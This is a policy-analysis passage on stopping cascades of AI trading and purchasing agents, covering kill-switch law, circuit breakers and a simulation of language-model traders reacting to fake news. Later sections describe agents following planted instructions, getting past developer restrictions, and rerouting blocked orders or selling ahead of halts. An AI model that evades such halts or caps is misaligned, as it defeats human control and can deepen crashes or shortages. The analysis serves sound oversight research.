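SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, is the main US rule on automated share trading. It applies to brokers that have direct access to an exchange or similar trading system, or that give customers such access. Brokers must have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look mistaken because of their price, size or repetition. With narrow exceptions, the broker alone must directly control them. The broker must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

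The SEC's market access rule does not mention a kill switch. The SEC brought its first case under the rule against Knight Capital, which paid $12 million to settle. The rule might have stopped Knight's router if the firm had followed it properly, but it was not designed to stop a cascade in which every broker stays within its own limits. It also does not cover futures or currencies.

European law is more explicit. Article 12 of the EU regulation RTS 6, which has applied since January 2018, requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality". A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, including those from its clients, on every trading venue it is connected to. It must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. The requirement does not extend to reversing completed trades. It also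 does not cover spot currency deals, which are not financial instruments under EU law, so it would have missed much of the sterling trading that went wrong in 2016.

A companion regulation gives trading venues a kill function of their own. An exchange can use it to cancel a member's unexecuted orders, for example after a regulator has suspended that member. In the United States, Section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act lets the SEC suspend trading in a single stock for up to ten business days, or all trading on an exchange for up to 90 days if the President does not object. The SEC therefore already has the legal authority to stop many firms at once in the stock market. It could not realistically use that authority within the five minutes of a flash crash, but it could in a crisis that lasted for days.

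Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers a wider range of industries. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can bring them to a halt in a safe state, using a "stop" button or a similar procedure. This requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to delay it until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

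The Act's list of high-risk systems includes safety components in electricity supply, but not share trading or ordinary purchasing. The medicines example would probably fall outside Article 14. That includes the bank's credit agent, because the entry on creditworthiness covers people and the wholesalers are companies. The Act also doesn't impose the duties of professional users on people who run agents for personal purposes. Where Article 14 applies, it provides a separate stop button for each system but puts nobody in charge of stopping them all.

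A lack of legal authority may be a more common obstacle to stopping AI systems than a lack of technology. According to Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*, Oren Perez's September 2026 paper *The Law of Stop* analysed 1,213 AI incidents and found that about 80 per cent had no usable stop. In four out of five of those cases, or roughly 780 incidents, the missing element was legal rather than technical. The result depends on how Perez classified the incidents, and it does not show how often AI systems in general lack a stop.

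### The claim that 72 per cent of US banks lack a kill switch

A widely repeatable figure suggests that most US banks could not stop even their own AI. It comes from Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), an April survey of 230 US banking professionals. One question was "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?" Respondents chose from four answers:

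| Answer | Share | Approximate number out of 230 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory reporting for AI failures | 37.83% | 87 |
| Model kill-switch protocols | 34.35% | 79 |
| Customer remediation or preparedness for adversarial attacks | 27.82% | 64 |

The first two answers add up to 72 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent if everyone had answered at random. This is some evidence that bankers worry more about reporting and kill switches than about the other two areas. It does not show how many banks lack a kill switch, because the question asked where a bank was weakest, and even a bank with excellent kill switches would have a weakest area. The respondents were also individuals, and several may have worked for the same bank.

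The misreading began with the publisher's own press release, in which Wolters Kluwer (2026) wrote that 34.35 per cent of respondents had said kill-switch protocols "aren't in place", although the survey had not asked that. American Banker's headline, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, then applied the combined figure to banks. The article itself reports the question more accurately. It also notes a real gap in supervision, which is that the model guidance revised in April by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, does not apply to generative or agentic AI.

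### How regulators' views moved in 2026

In January the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to "potential serious harm", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, disputed this in a letter that the committee published in April. *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) reported that the Bank was already testing whether AI agents might herd, all selling at once and deepening a fall.

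The committee also complained that the Treasury had not used its power to bring major AI and cloud companies under the Critical Third Parties regime, which lets financial regulators set rules for important suppliers and give them directions. The regime could matter a great deal in a cascade, because a supplier may be able to reach the agents of many banks at once. In April the Treasury expected to make its first decisions about which companies to include by the end of the year.

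Firms were meanwhile losing confidence that a person could check everything an agent did. A Bank of England (2026) summary of discussions with firms in February noted that agentic AI challenged the idea of a "human-in-the-loop". The Bank's Breeden (2026) agreed in June, saying in *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers in Sintra, that relying on a person to approve all of an agent's actions was "unlikely to be realistic". Breeden raised the possibility of guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank was running simulations with Germany's Bundesbank and the BIS Innovation Hub that could help show whether such guardrails were needed. Breeden did not propose a design or say who would operate the guardrails.

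The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, recommends human approval for some agent actions but not all. Its non-binding draft, also from June, suggested human approval for high-risk actions such as payments above a threshold, according to The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). The final version, in October, asks firms to set clear, risk-based criteria for when an agent must seek approval. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" and instead warned that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

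Approval thresholds are useful against one agent's expensive mistake but much less so against a cascade of small actions. If a bank requires approval for transfers above $1 million, the agents of 100,000 customers could each move $50,000, a total of $5 billion, without needing approval. A limit on total hourly withdrawals across all customers would catch this, but it would also delay customers with good reasons to move their money.

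In September Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, published an article on advanced AI. The best-known label for his proposal, a "kill switch", comes from Popowicz (2026), *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, but the passages quoted elsewhere are less specific. The National's *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor* (2026) quotes Bailey as wanting "credible points of intervention" and as saying that regulation was not the right place to start. Ingham (2026), in *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*, reported that he first wanted rigorous testing, before and after deployment, to ensure that "intervention is both possible and effective". Bailey was mainly worried about a model that improves itself until it "progressively governs itself". A way to interrupt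 one such model would not necessarily stop a market full of ordinary agents.

In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that AI trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. In less than a year, regulators had moved from defending their existing approach to discussing how to stop a whole market, but they had not yet given anyone a new power to do so.

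### Switching off a shared model

If many firms' agents run on the same AI model, the company that provides it may be able to stop them all. Several US bills would let the government order the company to do so. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would require developers to be able to throttle or shut down their models, and would let top federal officials order a shutdown. Under the FRONTIER Act, independent experts would alert the secretary of commerce to catastrophic risks, and the secretary could then stop the use of a model. Neither bill had reached a committee vote by August, according to Mother Jones' *The threat of human extinction will get Congress to act* (2026). In September the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track another bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

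California has gone a little further. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a panel of experts to study emergency shutdowns for advanced models, two years after he vetoed a bill that would have required them, according to The Indian Express's *What is a kill switch* (2026).

The British government rejected the idea the same month. The Cabinet Office said it "cannot simply turn AI off", because somebody could host the same model elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. This objection is strong if the danger is a criminal or a hostile state with a copy of the model, but weaker for a cascade among law-abiding firms, because most of them would need time to move their agents to another host. Even an hour's interruption could give people enough time to cancel the most harmful orders.

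A better objection is that switching off a model is too blunt. In the medicines example, it might stop the hospitals' purchasing agents, but it might also stop agents that were correcting the false notice of a delay. It would not stop agents built on other models or withdraw instructions already sent. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of a payment that another system continues to process after the agent has stopped. The article also cites guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may need to cut agents' network access and their links to the infrastructure running their models.

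### Authorities with AI of their own

In *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (2024), economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue that AI could compress a financial crisis that once took days or weeks into minutes or hours. Central banks usually prefer to judge each crisis as it comes, which may be too slow. Danielsson and Uthemann want authorities to have their own AI systems, linked directly to those of private firms, so that they can test how the firms' systems would respond to a shock. They also want support, such as emergency lending or purchases, to start automatically when a measure of stress crosses a set level.

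Such a facility would remove the agents' reason to start a run, without switching any of them off. Suppose a share is worth £100 and betting against it costs £5. If enough agents bet against it to push the price down to £80, each gains £20, a profit of £15 after the cost of the bet. If everyone knows that the central bank will buy at £96, an agent can gain at most £4, so it would lose at least £1. A credible promise to buy may therefore prevent a run without the central bank spending anything.

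The same promise can encourage recklessness, because an investor who can always sell to the central bank at £96 risks losing only £4. Danielsson and Uthemann accept that firms could exploit a badly designed facility. The price may also be falling for a good reason. If the share is really worth £70, the central bank loses £26 on each one it buys. Legislators may reasonably hesitate to let software commit public money on those terms.

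Private firms have little incentive to let a regulator probe their trading systems, and an authority's AI could have the same blind spots as those systems if it ran on the same models. The approach is more fundamentally limited outside finance, because no authority can create goods such as insulin in an emergency the way a central bank can create money.

Davis (2026), in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision*, reported on 4 December that regulators were using AI to monitor firms' exposures and communication. That could help them notice a cascade sooner, but letting AI decide when to intervene would be a much bigger step.

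### When competitors stop together

If no authority can order a halt, firms could agree on one themselves, but competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Traders faced this problem after the pound crashed in 2016, when they did not feel able to agree even on the night's lowest price.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a deliberate slowdown in the development of advanced AI, and the heads of several rival companies expressed support. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need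 to wait for one.

A lawsuit is only an allegation, and a one-hour emergency halt would probably be much easier to defend than a lasting slowdown. But the legal risk could still delay a halt, because a wholesaler's lawyer is unlikely to approve an agreement with competitors to stop selling immediately when asked in the middle of the night.

A regulator's order to stop the agents would largely solve the legal problem of rival firms coordinating a shutdown, because each firm would be obeying the law rather than making a deal with its rivals. Rules agreed beforehand under a regulator's supervision could also help, as they do on stock exchanges. Most other industries have no regulator with that role, so before a cascade starts, their firms would need to settle whether they can legally coordinate a shutdown.

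### Across borders and in war

A national regulator can close its own exchange, but it has little power over agents that foreign firms run abroad. Bailey told G20 finance ministers in August that the risks of advanced AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). In a later interview, he called for more international testing and for access to the American companies' latest models. President Trump has rejected global oversight of those companies, according to Mediafax's *Șeful Băncii Angliei, avertisment cu privire la Inteligența Artificială*.

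After a summit between the United States and China in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue between the two countries on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). If a cascade began in one country, such a channel could help the other recognise it sooner and avoid mistaking it for an attack. But each government would still have to decide whether to stop its own firms' systems.

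A cascade would be hardest to stop in war. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes the danger of a "flash war", in which two countries' automated weapons respond to each other so quickly that an accident escalates before commanders can intervene. Regulators could add circuit breakers to the stock market after 2010 because they had authority over everyone trading there, but no one has that authority over both countries in a war. A country that stops its own weapons first may also leave itself open to attack.

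Enemies can still agree on limits in advance, since neither gains from a war that starts by accident. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed in 1972 on rules to prevent incidents between their ships. A hotline is useful in a crisis that lasts for hours, but if automated weapons exchange fire within seconds, only a halt that each side has already built into its own weapons can come in time.

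## How well automatic halts work

If people are too slow to stop a cascade, rules they wrote beforehand might stop it, as an exchange's software did in May 2010. Automatic halts have a good record of stopping activity once triggered. They are less reliable at triggering when they should, and it is often unclear how much the pause helped. Nearly all the evidence comes from stock markets, where a rule can use prices as its trigger.

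### Three kinds of automatic halt

A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in all shares at once. MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by the US exchanges and their industry advisers, explains the American version:

1. Before the market opens, a central data service works out what a fall of 7, 13 or 20 per cent from the previous day's close would mean for the S&P 500 share index.
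2. From 9:30 a.m. the service receives a new value of the index every second and compares it with those levels.
3. If the index is down 7 per cent, the service alerts the exchanges, and each one halts the shares listed on it.
4. After 15 minutes, each share reopens with an auction, which matches the waiting orders at a single price.

A fall of 13 per cent leads to another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the day. The two shorter halts can each happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m.

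Limit Up-Limit Down, which US exchanges introduced in stages from April 2013, applies to each company's shares separately. It bars trades outside a band around the shares' average price over the previous five minutes. For large companies the band is typically 5 per cent either side. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in those shares pauses for five minutes.

This rule can miss a steady fall because the average moves with the price. After five minutes of such a fall, the average is roughly the price from two and a half minutes earlier, so a share must lose about 2 per cent a minute to reach a 5 per cent band. A share that loses 1 per cent a minute could fall for half an hour without a pause.

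A firm or its broker can limit a single agent by running a program, separate from the AI model, that checks each order before it reaches the market. The program rejects any order that would take the agent's holdings above a cap, and it can block all further trades once the agent's losses reach a set level. A related control freezes an agent's new orders for a few minutes after a sudden fall in the price. US and EU law already requires some controls of this kind for automated trading.

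### Choosing the trigger

US exchanges have repeatedly changed the level that triggers a market-wide halt. They adopted the first of these circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones index lost 22.6 per cent in a day. The triggers were set in points, so they became smaller percentages of the index as share prices rose. When the breaker first halted trading, on 27 October 1997, the index was down only 4.54 per cent. Trading resumed after half an hour, and 24 minutes later the index reached the second trigger, which closed the market for the day.

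SEC staff concluded that the triggers were much too low, since the market had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. The exchanges raised them to 10, 20 and 30 per cent. In the flash crash of 2010 the index fell about 9 per cent, so the market-wide breaker did not trip. The exchanges then lowered the triggers to today's levels.

On Monday 24 August 2015 the market-wide breaker failed to trigger because the S&P 500 index was out of date. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints the main findings of a later study by SEC staff. By 9:35 a.m. the most heavily traded fund that follows the index was down 7.8 per cent, but the published index never fell by more than 5.2 per cent. The index's publisher generally used prices from each share's main exchange. The New York Stock Exchange opens shares partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38 per cent of its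 S&P 500 companies. The index still used Friday's closing prices for the rest.

Meanwhile, Limit Up-Limit Down repeatedly paused some securities. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 pauses, 1,058 of them in just 327 exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that investors can buy and sell like shares. The average affected product paused more than three times. Traders had trouble pricing a fund when many of the shares it owned had not opened. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a fund that follows Nasdaq shares was also extremely volatile, even though those shares had opened on time. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, by SEC economists Gerig and Murphy, attributes the pauses to trading surging while market makers withdrew.

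A five-minute pause does not reveal what a fund is worth, which may be why so many funds paused repeatedly. The missed market-wide halt probably did little harm, because the S&P 500 fund had already climbed back above its opening price by 9:40.

### China in January 2016 and the United States in March 2020

China's market-wide circuit breaker lasted four trading days. A fall of 5 per cent in the main share index paused trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7 per cent closed the market for the day. On both 4 and 7 January 2016, the index hit the first trigger, then hit the second within minutes of trading resuming. On 7 January the market closed less than half an hour after opening, and the regulator suspended the breaker that evening. *Unintended consequences of market wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the process by which trading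 reveals what shares are worth.

The American breaker did much better in March 2020, when fear of the pandemic triggered it four times in eight trading days. These figures come from the MWCB Working Group:

| Date | Halt began | Index at the day's low | Index at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
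| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

Each time, the exchanges promptly halted more than 9,000 securities, and every company in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. But the CME had to halt share-index futures by hand. It did not receive the data service's messages, so its staff listened to a conference call and stopped trading about a minute late. About 4,400 contracts traded during these delays. A minute hardly mattered on these days, but it would have been far too long in the flash crash of 2010.

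It is harder to say whether the halts calmed the market. The index fell further after all four. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm, because prices fluctuated less after trading resumed. But most of the group's members ran the halts themselves. Three of the four halts also came within six minutes of the opening, when prices are usually most erratic, so some of the calm would probably have come without them.

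*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a comparison designed to separate the effect of the halts from other changes. It finds that prices became more volatile and trading more expensive immediately after the market reopened, but trading volume also rose and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest. It concludes that the halts helped overall.

These halts are better evidence that a large market can stop and restart in good order than that a halt can end a cascade. Investors were selling because of a real pandemic, which continued after the 15-minute halts.

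### The magnet effect

An automatic halt can also worsen a fall in prices before trading stops. Traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell while they can, which pushes the price towards the level that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, show how nearing a circuit breaker's trigger can make a halt more likely even if nobody panics. They model the same market with and without a circuit breaker. The more optimistic investors borrow money to buy extra shares. Normally they can avoid owing more than they own by selling gradually as the price falls. They cannot do this while the market is closed, so they have to sell shares to reduce their borrowing before a halt. The more pessimistic investors will buy those shares only at a lower price. Prices therefore become much more volatile near the trigger,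 which makes a halt more likely than if volatility had stayed the same.

Suppose an investor puts in $100, borrows $200 and buys $300 of shares. If the shares fell by a third, the investor's own $100 would be gone. While the market is open, the investor can wait and sell after a fall of 10 or 15 per cent. But if a halt might last until tomorrow, when the price is unpredictable, selling now is safer.

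In the model, circuit breakers can improve or reduce investors' welfare, according to the 2023 abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023). The effect depends on how much of the trading shares risk sensibly and how much is irrational speculation, which a halt usefully interrupts.

The evidence from real markets is mixed. Chen and colleagues report that their data support the model's predictions. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of shares that rose to their daily price ceilings during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull of the ceiling was six times as strong when the market index came within 3 percentage points of triggering a market-wide halt. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that the falls of March 2020 seemed to speed up as they neared the 7 per cent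 trigger. That is weak evidence, because falls that accelerate for other reasons are also the most likely to reach a trigger.

On the other side, research by WFE, the trade body of the world's exchanges, found that traders held back from aggressive selling just before the March 2020 halts. The MWCB Working Group also notes that the index fell 6.07 per cent on 11 March without reaching the 7 per cent trigger, and 12.18 per cent on 16 March without reaching the 13 per cent trigger. If selling increased strongly as the index neared a trigger, the index would probably have reached those levels. But this evidence covers only a few days in one month, and the group draws no conclusion about the 20 per cent trigger, which the market has never reached.

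Differences in the rules may explain much of the disagreement. US investors who failed to sell before a halt in March 2020 had to wait 15 minutes. In China, a second trigger only two percentage points below the first would close the market for the day, so investors had a strong reason to sell as soon as trading resumed. The 1997 US rule had a similar design and result. A short halt seems much less likely to start a rush to sell if the next trigger is much lower.

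Regulators could also base halts on how volatile the price is rather than how low it is. In the theoretical model of *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, this weakens the magnet effect, in which the price falls faster as it nears the trigger.

### A simulated market of AI agents

None of these halts had to stop many AI agents at once. The most detailed evidence on that case is a simulation by Mengxiao Wang and Nitesh Saxena in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* They first measured how three language models trade by giving each model 108 situations, three times each. In every situation, the model held 300 shares and saw recent prices and its profit or loss. Half the situations also included an unsourced report that the company was under investigation for accounting irregularities.

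OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77 per cent of the cases with the report, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all their shares. They differed more when there was no news. Luna did not trade. DeepSeek sold in 89 per cent of cases after a 6 per cent fall if it was already losing money, and Gemini sometimes bought and sometimes sold after a fall.

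Wang and Saxena also tested the three models on four hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three always sold in response to the fake press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes in 2000. DeepSeek and Gemini nearly always sold in response to a 2013 tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account and a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions on those two hoaxes, and the reason it gave was usually that the news needed confirmation. In response to a fake tweet about the drug maker Eli Lilly, Gemini sold in 97 per cent of decisions, DeepSeek in 25 per cent and Luna in none.

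Some of the apparent caution came from recognising an old hoax, so a model may still fall for a new one. When the Associated Press tweet named Barack Obama, as the original did, Gemini sold 28 per cent of the time and often identified the 2013 hack. When "the President" replaced his name, it sold 96 per cent of the time.

The simulated market has a single share, worth $100 throughout, and traders who buy whenever it is cheaper than that. Each agent holds 300 shares and decides every 240 seconds, at staggered times, with the probabilities that Wang and Saxena had measured. They ran each setting 50 times and tested three shocks:

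- a fake headline, which lowers the price by only 0.1 per cent if there are no agents
- a large sell order with no attacker, which lowers it by 2.6 per cent
- a crash like that of 2010, which lowers it by 9.2 per cent

With 400 agents, the fake headline caused a market crash (a fall of at least 5 per cent) in every run, whichever model the agents used. Together the agents held 120,000 shares, the same number as in the large sell order, but they sold within about four minutes instead of ten, faster than buyers could absorb the shares.

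The table gives the average of the deepest falls with 400 DeepSeek agents, the worst of the three models in the two shocks without news:

| Protection | Fake headline | Large sell order | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Limit Up-Limit Down | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Agents need a second source for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
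| Hard limits on each agent | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Fast freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Fast freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Limit Up-Limit Down did not pause trading in any of the 300 headline runs, which covered all three models with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' sales were spread over four minutes, and the five-minute average that sets the price band fell along with the price. A steady 8 per cent fall over four minutes leaves the price about 5 per cent below that average only at the very end, so the price never stays at the edge of the band for the 15 seconds needed to trigger a pause. In the 2010-sized crash, the rule paused trading twice per run on average, but the agents still made the crash worse.

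The fast freeze blocked the agents' new orders for ten minutes if the price fell unusually far within a minute. The hard limits capped each agent's holdings and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3 per cent. Neither control had to wait for a language model to respond. Together they reduced the two shocks that involved no news to the size they would have been without agents. After the fake headline, the price still fell by 1.1 per cent because some agents sold before the freeze began.

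Requiring a second source removed the effect of the fake headline but did not help when agents reacted to prices. The check also has to work for nearly all agents. When it failed for half of the 400 agents, the market crashed in 88 per cent of runs.

The action a limit triggers turned out to be crucial. Wang and Saxena had a limit that stopped an agent from trading after a 3 per cent loss. When they replaced it with a stop-loss that sold the agent's shares at the same loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first sales pushed other agents past their limits, and those agents' sales pushed still more past theirs.

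Faster agents made matters worse. When DeepSeek agents decided every minute, they deepened the 2010-sized crash to 35.9 per cent.

The agents' ordinary trades can trigger the fast freeze. In an hour with no shock, it froze a market of 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and a market of 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. At ten minutes per freeze, the Gemini agents would be frozen for about 24 minutes of every hour without a shock, which few owners would accept. A less sensitive trigger reduced the time frozen to about 15 minutes for Gemini and two for DeepSeek. Combined with the hard limits, it still kept all three shocks within 1.5 percentage points of their level without agents.

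Wang and Saxena also tested whether a freeze would trap investors when bad news is true, by cutting the share's real value by 8 per cent. Without protection, the agents pushed the price about 10 per cent below the new value, and their owners did worse than if they had kept their shares. With the freeze and the limits, the price settled within 0.1 per cent of the new value.

### How far to trust the simulation

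The simulated market recovers easily because its builders assumed that the share has a known value, which changes only in the test of true news, and that buyers never lose their nerve or run out of money. In 2010, many real buyers withdrew. The simulation therefore probably makes recovery look too easy, but it may still be a fair guide to which controls stop the agents from adding to a fall.

The exact numbers of agents mean little outside the model, because the simulated share is thinly traded. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash in every run. That is still about 1 per cent of the AI trading accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, though those agents would all have to hold the same share and react alike. The number needed also depends on timing. When each agent had its own decision cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed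 the market in 13 per cent of runs, and 600 did so in 97 per cent.

Most runs used a fixed table of probabilities instead of asking a model for each decision. Wang and Saxena checked this shortcut by letting Luna make the decisions live for ten minutes after the headline. With 200 agents, the market crashed in nine of ten runs, as it had with the table.

A more serious limitation is that the agents never learn that a freeze exists. They cannot hurry to sell before it begins, so the simulation rules out the magnet effect. Every agent in the protected runs also has the same controls, whereas in a real market some brokers might not impose them.

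### Halts where there is no price

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose circuit breakers for whole economies of AI agents, which would trade services with one another inside a controlled marketplace. Software would monitor for signs of trouble, such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools very quickly.

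The response would depend on the danger. A mild danger might lead to a higher charge for each transaction or a limit on how often the fastest agents can send requests, while the most severe would lead to a pause on all non-essential activity. To stop a task completely, the system would also have to track any parts of it that an agent had passed on to others. Tomašev and colleagues have not tested any of this. Their proposal also assumes a marketplace whose operator can see and control everything in it, and the medicines example has no such operator.

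Choosing what to measure is also hard. A jump in transactions might come from a cascade or from the start of the working day. Many safeguards outside finance check one action at a time. For example, hospital software can block a dose outside the safe range, but it would pass an order for four months' supply of the right drug at the right strength.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* suggests a measure for one kind of cascade, in which a harmful message spreads from agent to agent. If a message reaches *k* agents and each follows it and passes it on with probability *p*, one affected agent affects *k × p* others on average. The message can keep spreading only if this number is above one. In one set of tests, the most resistant model followed planted instructions 10.7 per cent of the time. Even if that model passed on every instruction it followed, a message reaching nine agents would die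 out (9 × 0.107 = 0.96), while one reaching ten could keep spreading. A platform could therefore limit how many agents a message reaches. This would not help with the medicines, because the agents there pass on real orders and prices rather than planted instructions.

A rule for halting medicine orders could compare total orders with the amount patients are taking. An epidemic would raise both, but orders might rise first, so the rule would sometimes block hospitals that were right to stock up.

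The choice of baseline matters as much here as it does for share prices. Suppose a rule trips when a day's orders reach twice the average of the previous seven days. If orders grow by 20 per cent a day, the rule never trips because the average grows too. After two weeks, orders are almost 13 times their normal level. A rule that tripped at twice last month's daily average would stop them on the fourth day.

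Deciding when to restart is another problem. The US stock market reopens after 15 minutes whether or not anyone knows why it fell. Tomašev and colleagues would let their marketplace resume full operation only after someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. This is safer if the cascade would otherwise start again, but it could take a long time. Regulators took almost five months to publish their full explanation of the 2010 crash, and hospitals could not wait that long for medicines. A pause would have to exempt urgent orders, and any hospital that feared a shortage would have a good reason to call its order urgent.

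## Whether adaptive agents weaken the comparison with flash crashes

Past flash crashes are reassuring only if AI agents would respond to a halt much as the trading programs of 2010 did. Critics say that those programs followed fixed rules, so a pause could break the feedback loop between them. The same halt could fail against adaptive agents, which change their behaviour in response to events. They might sell before the pause begins, move to a market that is still open, carry on with the same plan when trading resumes, or learn strategies that nobody chose.

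The premise about 2010 is only partly true. The mutual fund's program did follow a fixed rule, and it kept selling for more than five minutes after the pause. The fall ended anyway because others started buying. Some of the traders in that market were people, who adapt. They know the exchange's rules, guess when a halt is coming and call another dealer when the exchange closes. Halts have always had to work on participants who could respond to them. It is reasonable to worry that AI agents could respond faster, and that thousands of accounts could respond in the same way at once, but this worry is narrower than the critics' argument suggests.

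### Selling before the halt

The magnet effect could apply to AI agents too, even if none of them is trying to exploit the market. An agent told to limit its owner's losses could sell after a 6 per cent fall simply because trading stops at 7. It might not have to learn this from experience, because the levels that halt US share trading are public and probably appear in a language model's training data.

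The evidence that human investors sell early is mixed, and there is hardly any evidence that AI agents do, because the agents in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* could not learn that a freeze existed. A good test would put the same agents through several halts and record whether they sold earlier each time.

Project Logos could come close to such a test. The Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank launched it in June 2026 to observe language-model agents that manage portfolios in a simulated market. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the project will compare the agents with managers that follow fixed rules, which is roughly the comparison needed to test the critics' argument. It will examine how the agents interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints over time, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. The published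 plan does not mention trading halts or include results. Because the project concerns which assets to hold, it may also reveal more about slow herding than about the last minute before a halt.

### Moving to another market

When the CME paused trading in sterling futures in October 2016, the pound kept falling on other platforms. This didn't require adaptive programs, because ordinary trading software can already send orders to whichever exchange is open.

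An AI agent could also find substitutes that nobody had listed. If it cannot sell a share, it might sell a fund that owns the share. In the medicines example, a hospital's agent that reaches the cap on one brand of a drug could order another brand or buy through a sister hospital. It would be doing its job, since the hospital wants the drug and nobody told the agent why the cap was there. Agents sometimes get past restrictions, including ones their own developers set.

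How well a trading halt works depends on how many blocked orders the agents reroute. Suppose that without a halt each round of orders would be twice as large as the last, and that the halt covers trading venues handling 60 per cent of orders. If blocked orders stay blocked, each round is 0.8 times the last (2 × 0.4), and the rush dies out. If the agents reroute half of the blocked orders, 70 per cent get through and each round is 1.4 times the last (2 × 0.7), so the halt slows the rush but doesn't end it.

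However capable an agent is, it can redirect orders only to places where its owner has an account. Restricting an agent to one wholesaler is probably a better defence than trying to predict which substitutes it will think of. But hospitals use several wholesalers so that trouble at one does not leave them short, and the restriction would weaken that protection.

### Carrying on with the same plan

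A pause stops an agent's trades but doesn't change its goal. The same is true of simpler programs and of people. The mutual fund's program kept selling after the pause, and Chinese investors resumed selling as soon as their market reopened in January 2016.

A pause can even concentrate the trading it delays. Suppose an agent has to sell 60,000 shares within an hour and sells 1,000 a minute. A 15-minute pause halfway through leaves it with 30,000 shares and 15 minutes, so it has to sell 2,000 a minute. If many agents have similar deadlines, the market reopens with twice as much selling per minute as before.

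An adaptive agent could respond to a trading halt better or worse than a fixed program. It could ask its owner whether the deadline still matters. It could also take the halt as a sign that things are worse than it had thought and sell everything at once, even with no intention of defeating the halt.

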